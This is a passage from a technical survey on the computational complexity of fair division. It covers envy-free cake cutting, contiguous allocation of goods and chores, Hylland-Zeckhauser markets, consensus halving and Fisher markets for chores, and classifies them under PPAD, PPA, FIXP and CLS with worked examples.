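2. Agent i's envy towards the owner of piece i is at most η, so Uᵢ(P_σ(i)) ≥ Uᵢ(Pᵢ) − η = qᵢ + 3 − η. The same holds for piece π(i). Together with step 1, this gives q_σ(i) ≥ max(qᵢ, q_π(i)) − η.
3. We add up these inequalities for all the agents. Every piece has exactly one owner, so the prices q_σ(i) have the same sum as the prices qᵢ, whatever the assignment σ. Therefore

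 Σᵢ max(0, q_π(i) − qᵢ) = Σᵢ (max(qᵢ, q_π(i)) − qᵢ) ≤ Nη.

4. The left side adds up all the price increases on one trip around the cycle. The trip leads from the cheapest piece to the most expensive one, so the increases add up to at least the difference between their prices. No two prices therefore differ by more than Nη.

For example, suppose three pieces have prices 5, 7 and 6 in cyclic order. In an exactly envy-free division, the three agents would need pieces that cost at least 7, 7 and 6, a total of 20. But the three pieces cost only 18 in total, so an exactly envy-free division cannot have these prices.

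Each agent needs both bonuses. With a bonus only in slot i, step 2 would give q_σ(i) ≥ qᵢ − η, which is trivially true if every agent receives the piece in their own slot. There must also be a single cycle, because with several separate cycles the prices would be nearly equal only within each cycle.

The intervals J_v now make some pieces shorter than others. Each player v has a set S_v of 32(s + 1) pieces, and the sets do not overlap. The cycle visits piece a_v + 1, then all of S_v, with piece a_v last, and then a piece that belongs to no set. Pieces a_v and a_v + 1 lie on either side of player v's cut. Agents a_v and a_v + 1 have an extra bonus on J_v, which the cut divides into z_v for piece a_v and 1 − z_v for piece a_v + 1. Their other bonuses are a little smaller to compensate.

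| Agent i | Bonus on piece i | Bonus on piece π(i) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_v + 1 | 3 − z_v | 3 | z_v |
| a_v | 2.5 + z_v | 2.5 | −z_v |
| any other | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is z_v where the cycle enters S_v and −z_v where it leaves. We therefore define the price of a piece in S_v as its length plus z_v, and the price of a piece in no set as its length. Value minus price is again the same for pieces i and π(i). It is at least 2 for these two and at most 1 for all others, so the summation argument still works. Since all prices are nearly equal, every piece in S_v is about z_v shorter than a piece in no set.

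### Reading off the equilibrium

The slots form s + 1 consecutive groups of 32(s + 1) slots each. Kawase and colleagues first put 32 pieces of each set S_v in every group. Whenever v is an in-neighbour of u, they move twelve pieces of S_v from group u + 1 to group u. Player u's cut comes at the end of group u, so 32u + 12 pieces of S_v now come before it instead of 32u. The pieces fit into the groups because each u has at most two in-neighbours.

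Suppose all prices equal q. The total length of the cake is then NB = Nq − 32(s + 1) Σ z_v, which gives q = B + Σ z_v/(s + 1). The pieces before player u's cut have a total length of

a_u·q − 32u Σ z_v − 12(Az)_u = a_u·B − 12(Az)_u.

If the sets were spread evenly, the shorter pieces would not move the cut at all, because the other pieces would make up for them. Twelve extra pieces of S_v move it to the left by 12z_v. Player u's cut is therefore 12(Az)_u to the left of the end of its slot, with an error of at most 1/100 because the prices are only nearly equal. Apart from this error, every player satisfies

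z_v = clip(13/2 − 12(Az)_v).

| (Az)_v | 13/2 − 12(Az)_v | z_v |
|---|---|---|
| 5/12 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 11/24 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 13/24 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/12 | −1/2 | 0 |

The number z_v falls from 1 to 0 as the sum rises from 11/24 to 13/24. A 1/12-approximate equilibrium only requires z_v to be close to 1 when the sum is below 5/12 and close to 0 when it is above 7/12. At those points the cut is 1/2 beyond the end of J_v, so an error of 1/100 does not violate this condition. Since 1/12 is less than 1/6, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and so is finding the division of the cake.

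In one example game, player 2 has in-neighbours 1 and 3, player 3 has in-neighbour 2, and player 1 has none. Player 1's cut stays at the end of its slot, so z₁ = 1. The sum for player 2 is then at least 1, which moves player 2's cut at least 12 to the left, past J₂, so z₂ = 0. Player 3's cut therefore stays at the end of its slot, so z₃ = 1. These values form an exact equilibrium.

The problem is hard even for simple cakes. After rescaling, each agent's density takes only the values λ and 2λ, with the same λ for all agents, and has at most six breakpoints. The permitted envy is ε = 1/(8000N⁴), where N is the number of agents. One factor of N² arises because price differences may add up over N pieces, and the other comes from rescaling a cake of length 40N². Exact envy-free cake cutting is also PPAD-hard, because an exactly envy-free division is ε-envy-free for every ε. Together with the membership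 proofs, these results make the exact and approximate versions PPAD-complete. OpenAI's ChatGPT produced a first version of the reduction, which Kawase and colleagues corrected and simplified.

### A fixed number of agents

The number of agents in this reduction grows with the size of the game. For listed densities, a reduction with a fixed number of agents would give every problem in PPAD a polynomial-time algorithm, because the earlier method of trying every order and every choice of breakpoints takes polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed.

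The situation is different if the input describes each valuation by a program that computes the value of any interval, since such a valuation can have exponentially many pieces. The table shows what is known about finding an ε-envy-free division in this case, with ε given in binary. A valuation is monotone if enlarging an interval never lowers its value, so every additive valuation is monotone.

| Agents | Monotone valuations | General valuations |
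|---|---|---|
| 3 | polynomial time | UEOPL-hard |
| 4 or 5 | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| 6 | open | PPAD-complete |
| 7 to 12 | UEOPL-hard, even if additive | PPAD-complete |
| 13 or more | PPAD-complete, even if additive | PPAD-complete |

UEOPL is a class inside PPAD. Its basic problem is to find the end of a single path along which an easily computed quantity keeps rising. UEOPL-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than PPAD-hardness, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest UEOPL problems either.

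For general valuations, Hollender and Rubinstein proved PPAD-hardness for four agents, even if all four have the same valuation. Hollender, Maystre and Risse (2026), in *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves*, proved PPAD-hardness for three agents. They reduce from the problem of finding a point where two curves cross, given that the curves' positions force them to cross.

Deng, Qi and Saberi found an efficient algorithm for three monotone agents, and Hollender and Rubinstein found one for four. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works for up to five. With three agents, we place a cut at m and ask each agent where they would divide [0, m] into two equally good pieces. We then cut at the middle one of the three marks. Any two of the agents can share these two pieces without envying each other. When m = 0, everyone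 prefers the remaining piece, [m, 1], and when m = 1, nobody does. Binary search quickly finds a point in between where one agent is indifferent between [m, 1] and their favourite of the other two pieces, while nobody strictly prefers [m, 1]. That agent takes [m, 1], and the others share the other two pieces.

For five agents, the method chooses four pieces, two on each side of m, that any four of the agents could share. It grows the pieces until the two on at least one side have no gap between them. It then searches for a position of m where some agent values the gap on the right as much as their favourite among the other pieces.

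In *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) independently found an algorithm for five agents with monotone valuations and proved the hardness results for seven and thirteen agents. Their hard valuations are additive but described by PL circuits, which let a few agents have exponentially many breakpoints. They adapt the prices and the cyclic order of Kawase and colleagues to a fixed number of agents. In the thirteen-agent construction, the cuts encode a point in a two-dimensional Brouwer problem.

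### Goods and chores in a row

The hardness of cake cutting carries over to indivisible goods arranged in a row. The goal there is envy-freeness up to c goods (EFc), which extends EF1 by allowing the removal of up to c goods from an envied bundle. Kawase and colleagues proved that finding a contiguous EFc allocation is PPAD-complete for every fixed c ≥ 1, even if every good has value 1 to one agent and 0 to everyone else, and all agents want the same number of goods.

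To prove membership in PPAD, we treat the m goods as a cake of length m, in which each good occupies an interval of length 1. An envy-free division of this cake may cut through goods. If we move each cut to the nearest gap between goods, an agent may lose nearly half a good at each end of their own piece, while another piece gains half a good at each end. Removing one good from that other piece may then not be enough to end the agent's envy.

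Kawase and colleagues therefore use a construction that Max Dupré la Tour and Ayumi Igarashi published in 2026. It gives each agent a piecewise-linear virtual value for every interval, and it includes a rule that turns any list of cuts into blocks of whole goods. An agent's virtual value for a piece is at most the value of the corresponding block, and at least the value of that block without the more valuable of its two end goods. The rule is the same for all agents, so it can round everyone's pieces at once.

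Suppose all the values are whole numbers. We add a bonus of 1/(2m) per unit of length to the virtual values, so that every nonempty piece has a positive value. The circuit proof for cakes then gives an exactly envy-free division. For any agent, this implies

value of own block ≥ virtual value of own piece ≥ virtual value of another piece − 1/2 ≥ value of the other block without one end good − 1/2.

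The first and last block values are both whole numbers, so we can drop the 1/2. The allocation is therefore EF1, and hence EFc for every c ≥ 1.

To prove hardness, Kawase and colleagues start from a hard cake-cutting instance and place k goods along the cake for each agent, which only that agent values. The r-th good is at the point where the cake to its left is worth (r − 1/2)/k to the agent. For example, if an agent has density 3/2 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half, and k = 4, the goods are at 1/12, 1/4, 5/12 and 3/4. The left half is worth 3/4 to the agent and contains three of the four goods.

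Given an EFc allocation of the goods, we cut the cake between each pair of neighbouring goods that the allocation separates. The number of an agent's goods in a block, divided by k, differs from the agent's value for the corresponding piece by at most 1/k. Since every good is worth 0 or 1, another block can contain at most c more of an agent's goods than the agent's own block does. The agent's envy in the cake is therefore at most (c + 2)/k, and choosing k ≥ (c + 2)/ε makes the division ε-envy-free.

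This reduction produces about n(c + 2)/ε goods, so it takes polynomial time only if 1/ε is at most polynomial in n. It therefore relies on cake cutting being hard for ε of order n⁻⁴. If cake cutting were hard only for exponentially small ε, the reduction would produce exponentially many goods.

The result also holds when c grows as a fixed power of m below 1, such as √m.

The problem is easy when c is a fixed fraction of m, say m/10. With ten or more agents, we can divide the row into blocks of nearly equal size, each with at most c goods (rounding c up), so removing c goods empties any block that someone envies. With fewer than ten agents, we can try all allocations.

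The hardness of dividing goods in a row also implies hardness for cakes with even simpler valuations. Kawase and colleagues start from the hardness of exact envy-freeness when only one agent wants each good, and replace each good with an interval of cake. Each agent then has the same positive density on all the intervals they want and density 0 elsewhere, and no two agents want the same part of the cake. Finding an ε-envy-free division remains PPAD-complete. But it is easy if each agent wants at most two intervals. The better one is worth at least half of the cake to that agent, so we can place the cuts such that every piece contains exactly one agent's better interval.

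For chores, Kawase and colleagues keep the same construction but set agent i's disutility for a piece F to 3|F| − Uᵢ(F), where |F| is the length of F. The disutility per unit of length is then 2 on ordinary stretches and 1 on the former bonus intervals. Pieces in S_v become longer by about z_v/2 instead of shorter by z_v. To move the cuts in the same direction as before, the reduction places 24 fewer pieces of S_v before player u's cut, instead of 12 more, whenever v is an in-neighbour of u. The cut again moves left by 12z_v, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

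The same placement of items then proves PPAD-hardness for indivisible chores in a row, where EFc lets an agent ignore up to c chores in their own bundle. Rounding an auxiliary cake proves membership in PPAD, as it does for goods. Finding a contiguous EF1 allocation of chores with additive costs is therefore PPAD-complete, as Vittorio Bilò, Martin Loebl and Cosimo Vinci had conjectured.

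## Recognising when another class fits better

FIXP fits a fair division problem better than PPAD when some input has only irrational solutions, because the exact problem is then not in PPAD. PPA fits better when the existence proof follows paths without a direction, because there may be no reduction to End-of-Line. CLS fits better when the problem is in PPAD and we can also reach a solution by improving a candidate step by step, because such a problem is probably not PPAD-hard.

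### When every solution is irrational

Suppose two agents share a cake and both have density 2t at the point t, so that the piece [0, t] is worth t² to each of them. Since the agents agree on the value of every piece, a division is envy-free only if both pieces are worth 1/2. The cut must therefore be at 1/√2, or about 0.7071. No algorithm can write this number down as a fraction, so the exact problem for such valuations is not in PPAD, or even in TFNP. The earlier rule that moves the cut towards the more valuable piece still works. It becomes

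t ↦ min(1, max(0, t + 1 − 2t²)),

and its only fixed point is 1/√2. But the rule multiplies t by itself, which a PL circuit cannot do.

FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced together with Linear-FIXP, consists of the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of an algebraic circuit. The circuit can use the PL gates and can also multiply and divide variables, provided it never divides by zero on its domain. An ordinary algorithm cannot process irrational numbers, so the solution map must be very simple, with each coordinate of the solution equal to a·y + b, where y is a single coordinate of the fixed point and a and b are rational. The definition doesn't depend much on the choice of gates. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) notes that addition, multiplication and max gates with rational constants are enough,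 and that adding gates for square roots or higher roots doesn't enlarge the class.

The OPT-gate that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues built for FIXP is more flexible than the linear-OPT-gate. The coefficients of its constraints can be gate inputs, and the constraints can be convex instead of linear. In return, it guarantees an optimal solution only if some point satisfies all the inequalities strictly and no equality constraint is redundant. To see why the gate needs such a condition, consider the problem

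maximise x₂ subject to x₁ + a·x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1,

where a is an input from 0 to 1. If a is positive, the solution is (0, 0), but if a is 0, it is (0, 1). The circuit inside the gate is continuous, so if it returns (0, 0) for a = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, then (0, 0) is also a possible output for a = 0, where it is wrong. The condition excludes this case, because for a = 0 the constraints force x₁ to be 0 and no point satisfies both strictly.

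### Being almost fair and being near a fair division

The solutions of a FIXP problem are real numbers, so we cannot compare FIXP directly with classes such as PPAD and TFNP. For an ordinary computer, the related task is to find a point with rational coordinates, each within a given ε of the corresponding coordinate of an exact solution. Such a point is called a strong approximation. A weak approximation only has to satisfy the conditions for a solution to within ε, and it can be far from every exact solution.

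For example, suppose two agents both value the first tenth of a cake at 0.4999, the last tenth at 0.5, and the part between them at 0.0001, spread evenly. The only envy-free cut is at 0.9. A cut at 0.1 leaves an envy of only 0.0002 but is far from 0.9. If both agents' value density is instead 2t at position t, any cut with an envy of at most 0.001 is within 0.0004 of the envy-free cut at 1/√2.

PPAD usually captures weak approximations, while FIXP captures strong ones. For PL circuits, the earlier linear program turns a good enough weak approximation into an exact solution, but this step fails when a circuit multiplies variables together. Vazirani and Yannakakis, in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, place FIXP between polynomial time and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and think it is probably closer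 to PSPACE.

The same fair division problem can therefore have different classifications for its approximate and exact versions. For cake cutting with very general valuations, Deng, Qi and Saberi proved that the approximate version is PPAD-complete, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that the exact version is FIXP-complete. In the exact version, an algebraic circuit gives each agent's value for every piece, and this value may depend on the whole division. Membership in FIXP follows from the circuit that sends flow from agents to pieces.

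The hardness proof is short, and a special case with identical agents contains the main idea. Let F be a function, given by an algebraic circuit, that maps the simplex of divisions to itself. In the division x, every agent values piece j at

max(0, xⱼ − Fⱼ(x)).

If x is envy-free, all pieces must have the same value, because the agents agree. If xⱼ were less than Fⱼ(x) for some j, piece j would be worth 0. But the coordinates of x and of F(x) both add up to 1, so some other piece k would have x_k greater than F_k(x) and would be worth more than 0, a contradiction. So xⱼ is at least Fⱼ(x) for every j, and because the sums are equal, x = F(x). The agents also have to be hungry, so the reduction first modifies F to keep every Fⱼ(x) at or above 1/(2n). An empty piece is then worth 0, and some other piece is worth more.

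With two agents, for instance, let x be the length of the left piece and F₁ = 3/4 − x²/2. The left piece is worth max(0, x + x²/2 − 3/4) and the right piece max(0, 3/4 − x − x²/2). The two values are equal only if x² + 2x = 3/2, which gives x = √2.5 − 1, or about 0.581.

Few real preferences look like this. Exact contiguous cake cutting is in FIXP for additive valuations given by algebraic circuits, but *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) lists whether the problem is FIXP-hard as an open question. The example with density 2t does not answer it, because irrational solutions rule out PPAD membership but do not show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in FIXP.

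### The Hylland–Zeckhauser scheme

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to assign n indivisible goods to n agents, one each, as when students share out dormitory rooms. Everyone gets one unit of artificial money and uses it to buy probabilities of receiving the goods. At given prices, each agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected value among those that cost at most 1 and whose probabilities add up to 1. In equilibrium, the probabilities for each good also add up to 1, so by a standard theorem they can be turned into a lottery over complete assignments. Nobody envies anyone else in expected value, because all agents have the same budget. The outcome is also Pareto-optimal if each agent picks the cheapest of their best lotteries.

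For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 care only about room A, while agent 3 values room A at 1, room B at 0.9 and room C at 0. At prices 2, 1 and 0, agents 1 and 2 each buy a 1/2 chance of room A and take a 1/2 chance of room C, which is free. Agent 3 spends its whole budget on room B.

This looks like a linear goods market with equal budgets, which we can solve in polynomial time. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 makes it much harder. Suppose an agent spends the whole budget on a mixture of a good with price p above 1 and another with price q below 1. The agent's probability of getting the expensive good is then

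(1 − q)/(p − q).

Gale's substitution does not help here. Using spending as the variable makes the budget constraint linear, but we then have to divide spending by prices to check that the probabilities add up to 1. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) cites a market with five agents and five goods, with every value equal to 0, 1/2 or 1, in which every exact equilibrium has an irrational price.

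Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium is in FIXP and conjectured that it is FIXP-complete. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved the conjecture, even when the algorithm has to return only the probabilities, not the prices. They start from Nash equilibria of three-player games, rewrite them as fixed points of quadratic functions, and express those functions using reciprocals. In the market, some agents fix the ratios between prices, and others produce the reciprocals through their budgets.

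Reciprocals are enough because we can compute products from them. Since 1/u − 1/(u + 1) = 1/(u² + u), we can subtract the reciprocal of u + 1 from that of u, then take the reciprocal of the result to get u² + u. Subtracting u leaves u², and squares give products through uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2. Shimizu uses reciprocals in a similar way to prove that circuits with loops are FIXP-complete even if their gates compute only linear functions cut off at 0 and 1 and the function 1/(1 + τx), for any fixed positive fraction τ.

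An ε-approximate equilibrium still gives each agent a total probability of 1 and allocates every good in full. But each agent may spend up to 1 + ε and receive an expected value up to ε below the best affordable one, where agents' values for goods lie between 0 and 1. The complexity depends on ε and on how many different values the agents use.

| Version of the problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| exact, at most two values per agent | polynomial time |
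| exact, any values | FIXP-complete |
| values 0, a and 1 for a fixed a, error of order 1/n | PPAD-complete |
| any values, some small constant error | PPAD-hard |
| any values, any constant error above about 0.0756 | polynomial time |

Panageas and colleagues proved the result for three values, and Liu, Tao and Yan found the algorithm in the last row. The hardness result for constant error combines a reduction from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture with OpenAI's proof of that conjecture.

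The scheme's requirement of equilibrium prices with equal budgets also moves the exact problem from PPAD to FIXP. If all agents pick the cheapest of their best lotteries, an equilibrium is envy-free and Pareto-optimal in expected value. But other lotteries have these properties too, and a rational one always exists. Tröbst and Vazirani proved that finding such a lottery exactly is PPAD-complete.

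### When the paths have no direction

In consensus halving, n agents with values for parts of an interval want to split it into two shares that every agent considers equal. *Hardness Results for Consensus-Halving* (2016) gives the example of two families dividing a piece of land so that every member of both families thinks the halves are worth the same. Unlike in cake cutting, the shares need not be contiguous. Making n cuts is always enough if we assign each of the n + 1 resulting pieces to a share by labelling it plus or minus.

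In the earlier cake example, agent 1 has density 1 everywhere, and agent 2 has density 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right half. A single cut cannot satisfy both, because agent 1 needs it at 1/2 and agent 2 at 1/3. With cuts at 1/4 and 3/4, the middle piece is worth 1/2 to agent 1 and 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 to agent 2. Labelling the middle piece plus and the two outer pieces minus solves the problem.

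The existence proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which states that every continuous map from the n-dimensional sphere to n-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. We describe a division by a list x of n + 1 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1. The absolute value of each number is the length of a piece, and its sign is the label. These lists form a surface that we can deform into a sphere, and negating a list swaps all its labels. For each agent i, let fᵢ(x) be the agent's value for the plus share minus their value for the minus share. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this difference, so fᵢ(−x) = −fᵢ(x). The theorem gives a point x where fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(−x) for every agent, so every fᵢ(x) is 0. In the example, this point is (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4).

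A discrete version of the theorem, Tucker's lemma, leads to a solution along paths, much as Sperner's lemma does for Brouwer's theorem. But the rule that directs Sperner's paths, such as keeping the same colour on the left, does not work for Tucker's lemma. A division and its opposite describe the same halving. Treating opposite points of an ordinary sphere as one point gives a surface that contains a Möbius strip, and left and right swap after one trip around the strip.

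PPA, which Papadimitriou introduced together with PPAD, is the class for undirected paths. In its basic problem, a circuit lists at most two neighbours for each n-bit string. Two strings are connected if each appears on the other's list. The all-zero string has exactly one neighbour, and the task is to find another string with exactly one. The earlier walk through chess players follows such a graph, because how the players pair off their games gives the paths no direction.

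Every problem in PPAD is also in PPA. Given the circuits S and P of an End-of-Line graph, we list the successor and predecessor of each node as its neighbours and ignore which is which. Any string with exactly one neighbour is an end of a path in the original graph. To show that every problem in PPA is also in PPAD, we would have to decide which neighbour comes next at each node, but a node in the middle of a path has two neighbours and no indication of which comes next. Storing the neighbour we came from does not help because, as with the doors in Scarf's algorithm, it adds a reversed copy of the known path, which ends at the starting node we already know. Nobody knows how to avoid this, and PPA may well be larger than PPAD.

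*Consensus Halving is PPA-Complete* (Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg, 2017) proved that consensus halving is PPA-complete when the two shares may differ by at most an exponentially small ε. Consensus halving was the first PPA-complete problem whose definition does not mention a circuit. *Hardness Results for Consensus-Halving* had already proved it PPAD-hard, but no one had proved that it belongs to PPAD. Because the problem is PPA-complete, such a proof would imply that PPA equals PPAD.

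Later hardness results covered much larger errors. Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg first extended theirs to polynomially small ε, and *Constant Inapproximability for PPA* (2022) proved that consensus halving is PPA-complete for every constant ε below 0.2. The exact problem is also PPA-complete for piecewise-constant valuations. These results also matter for necklace splitting, in which two thieves must cut an open necklace so that each gets half the beads of every colour, using at most as many cuts as there are colours. Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg showed that this problem is equivalent to an approximate version of consensus halving.

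A problem can involve both irrational solutions and undirected paths. If a single agent has density 2t, one cut halves the cake only at the irrational point 1/√2. *Consensus-Halving* (2020) notes that exact consensus halving is FIXP-hard for general valuations. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues mention a separate class, BU, for exact problems based on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem.

### When there is also a potential function

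In a Fisher market for chores, prices are payments to the agents. Agent i has to earn Bᵢ, and one unit of chore j gives the agent a disutility of dᵢⱼ. Each agent chooses a bundle of chores with the lowest disutility among those that pay at least Bᵢ. In equilibrium, the agents together do every chore in full. With linear disutilities, each agent then earns exactly Bᵢ and does only chores with the highest payment per unit of disutility for that agent. If Bᵢ is the same for all agents, the allocation is envy-free and Pareto-optimal, as it is for goods.

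Equilibrium prices in a linear Fisher market for goods are unique, but a market for chores can have several separate equilibria. Suppose two agents must earn 1 each, and the first has disutilities (1, 3) for two chores while the second has (3, 1).

| Prices | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Disutilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | all of chore 1 | all of chore 2 | 1 and 1 |
| (1/2, 3/2) | all of chore 1 and 1/3 of chore 2 | 2/3 of chore 2 | 2 and 2/3 |
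| (3/2, 1/2) | 2/3 of chore 1 | all of chore 2 and 1/3 of chore 1 | 2/3 and 2 |

There are no other equilibria. The prices must add up to 2, the total that the agents have to earn. If chore 1 pays between 1/2 and 1, agent 1 wants to do only chore 1 and can't earn the required 1 from it. If chore 1 pays less than 1/2, both agents want to do only chore 2, so chore 1 is left undone. The remaining cases are symmetric.

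Finding an equilibrium of such a market is in PPAD because linear disutilities are a special case of the separable piecewise-linear ones for which *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* uses a variant of Lemke's algorithm. The problem is also in PLS, the class of local search problems, as Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg, Peter McGlaughlin and Ruta Mehta proved for linear chores in *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (2022). A PLS problem has one circuit that proposes a replacement for each candidate and another that computes each candidate's score, called the potential. The task is to find a candidate whose proposed replacement does not have a better score. Such a candidate always exists because there are finitely many candidates, so the score cannot improve forever, but the search may take exponentially many steps.

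A problem in both PPAD and PLS is unlikely to be complete for either. If a PLS problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would also be in PLS, and nobody knows a reason to expect this. It is more natural to try to prove such a problem complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. It is also the class of problems that we can solve by gradient descent on a bounded domain. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a point in the direction in which a function decreases fastest. It stops at a fixed point, which the next step would not move, and the function's value is a potential.

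### The price potential for chores

For linear chores, there is an explicit potential for the prices. Let μᵢ(p) be the largest of the ratios pⱼ/dᵢⱼ, which is the best payment that agent i can get per unit of disutility. The potential is

Ψ(p) = −Σᵢ Bᵢ log μᵢ(p).

Liu, Ma and colleagues, building on earlier work on a related optimisation problem, show that the equilibrium prices are exactly the first-order points for maximising Ψ over positive prices with the right total. At a first-order point, Ψ has no positive slope in any permitted direction. Every local maximum is a first-order point, but so is any local minimum where Ψ is smooth, because the slope there is 0 in every permitted direction.

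In the example, let p be the price of chore 1, so that chore 2 has price 2 − p. As p increases from 0, Ψ rises from about −0.29 to a sharp peak of about 0.29 at p = 1/2. It then falls smoothly to 0 at p = 1, rises to a second sharp peak at p = 3/2, and falls back to about −0.29 as p approaches 2. The two peaks and the bottom of the valley between them are the three equilibria. Moving uphill from any starting point except p = 1 leads to one of the peaks. With many chores, the uphill path can be very long. Some algorithms find approximate equilibria in time polynomial in 1/ε, but they take exponential time if the input gives a tiny ε in binary.

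### Two proofs of CLS-completeness

In 2026, two groups independently proved that finding an exact equilibrium for linear chores is CLS-complete. Both start from the problem of finding a first-order point of a quadratic function

Q(x) = ½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

over the box [0, 1]ⁿ, which Fearnley and colleagues had shown to be CLS-complete. For maximisation, the slope of Q in each coordinate must be at most 0 where xᵢ = 0, at least 0 where xᵢ = 1, and exactly 0 in between. For example, x² − x has first-order points at 0, 1/2 and 1. Like Ψ in the market with two agents, it has a peak on each side and a valley in the middle.

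Liu, Ma and colleagues build a market whose potential imitates Q. They start with chores 0 to n and one agent for each chore. An agent has disutility 1 for chore 0 and for their own chore, and 1 + t for all others, where t is a small positive number. The prices encode x through

pⱼ = (1 + t·xⱼ)/(1 + t·x̄), with x₀ = 0,

where x̄ is the average of x₀, …, xₙ. At these prices, each agent's own chore is a best choice, so Ψ is the sum of the terms −log pⱼ. For small t, this is close to

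t²/(2(n + 1)) · Σ (xⱼ − x_k)²,

where the sum is over all pairs of chores. The quadratic part of Q is also a weighted sum of such squares, but with different weights. For instance, −2x₁x₂ = (x₁ − x₂)² − x₁² − x₂², and x₁² is the squared difference between x₁ and x₀. The reduction therefore has to subtract the right multiple of each square.

An additional agent contributes only a logarithm to Ψ, so it cannot produce a square directly. Liu, Ma and colleagues use the identity

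−½a² = −b|a| − ½(|a| − b)² + ½b².

It replaces a square with an absolute value, a constant, and another square that can be much smaller. If |a| is at most 1 and b = 1/2, then |a| − b is between −1/2 and 1/2. Repeating this with b = 1/4, 1/8 and so on halves the range each time. After ten steps, the remaining term has a slope below 0.001, and the absolute values have replaced everything else except constants. Each absolute value takes three more agents and two more chores. The reduction then adjusts the earning requirements to produce the linear part of Q and to cancel unwanted terms. The result is

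Ψ(p(x)) = C + αQ(x) + R(x),

where C and α are constants, α is positive, and the error R is too flat to matter. Every equilibrium therefore gives a point x that satisfies the first-order conditions for Q up to the required accuracy.

Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, encode constraints in the disutilities instead. They first turn the quadratic problem over the box into one whose constraints have the form zⱼ − zᵢ ≤ Cᵢⱼ. This requires functions close to squares, which they build from small flow networks. In a network with about 2 log₂N nodes, the minimum cost is a piecewise-linear function of the flow, with N pieces, so even an extremely accurate approximation needs few variables.

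Their market has one chore for each agent. Agent i has to earn wᵢ and has disutility wᵢ for their own chore and about wⱼ(1 + δCᵢⱼ) for chore j, where δ is tiny. The prices encode z through pᵢ = wᵢ(1 + δzᵢ). If agent i does some of their own chore in equilibrium, that chore must pay at least as well per unit of disutility as chore j. After division by the weights, this becomes

1 + δzⱼ ≤ (1 + δCᵢⱼ)(1 + δzᵢ),

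which is zⱼ − zᵢ ≤ Cᵢⱼ apart from a small error. Money that agents earn from other agents' chores supplies the multipliers in the first-order conditions.

The main step is to prove that every agent does some of their own chore in every equilibrium. All prices are close to the weights, and the earnings from other agents' chores cannot form a cycle. Kroer and colleagues split these earnings into paths, each starting at an agent who must earn more than their own chore pays. The total of these shortfalls is small, so no agent earns more than an eighth of their requirement from other agents' chores. A linear program then removes the remaining error. Their result holds even if every earning requirement is either 1 or 2ᵏ.

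### A case that is easy

Kroer and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear chores when the matrix of disutilities has rank at most two, so that every agent's list of disutilities is a combination of the same two lists. All markets with two agents or two chores are of this kind. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Order the agents and the chores so that, for each pair of neighbouring chores, the ratio of the first disutility to the second never decreases from one agent to the next.
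2. Choose an agent for each boundary between neighbouring chores, starting with agent 1 everywhere. Set the prices so that this agent is indifferent between the two chores, and scale them to add up to the total earning requirement.
3. Lay the earning requirements end to end along a line, and lay the prices end to end along the same line. For each boundary between two prices, choose the agent whose stretch contains it. If the boundary is also the end of a stretch, choose the agent whose stretch ends there.
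4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen agents no longer change. Each agent then earns from a chore the length of the overlap between their stretches.

For example, suppose three agents must each earn 1 and have disutilities (1, 1, 1), (9, 6, 4) and (7, 4, 2) for three chores. The third list is the second minus twice the first, so the disutility matrix has rank two.

| Chosen agents | Prices | Boundaries between prices | Next chosen agents |
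|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 9/8, 9/8, 3/4 | 9/8 and 9/4 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/2, 1, 1/2 | 3/2 and 5/2 | 2 and 3 |

In the equilibrium, agent 1 does 2/3 of chore 1. Agent 2 does the rest of chore 1 and half of chore 2, and agent 3 does the other half of chore 2 and all of chore 3. The chosen agents can only move later in the order, so with n agents and m chores, they change at most (n − 1)(m − 1) times. In the market with three equilibria, the algorithm stops immediately at the prices (1/2, 3/2).

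There are also polynomial-time algorithms for any fixed number of agents or any fixed number of chores.

### Other markets for chores

Small changes to the market can move the problem out of CLS. The table lists membership and hardness separately because the survey by Liu, Ma and colleagues includes only one of them for exchange markets.

| Market for chores | Membership | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
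| Fisher, linear | PPAD and PLS | CLS-hard |
| Fisher, separable piecewise-linear | PPAD | PPAD-hard |
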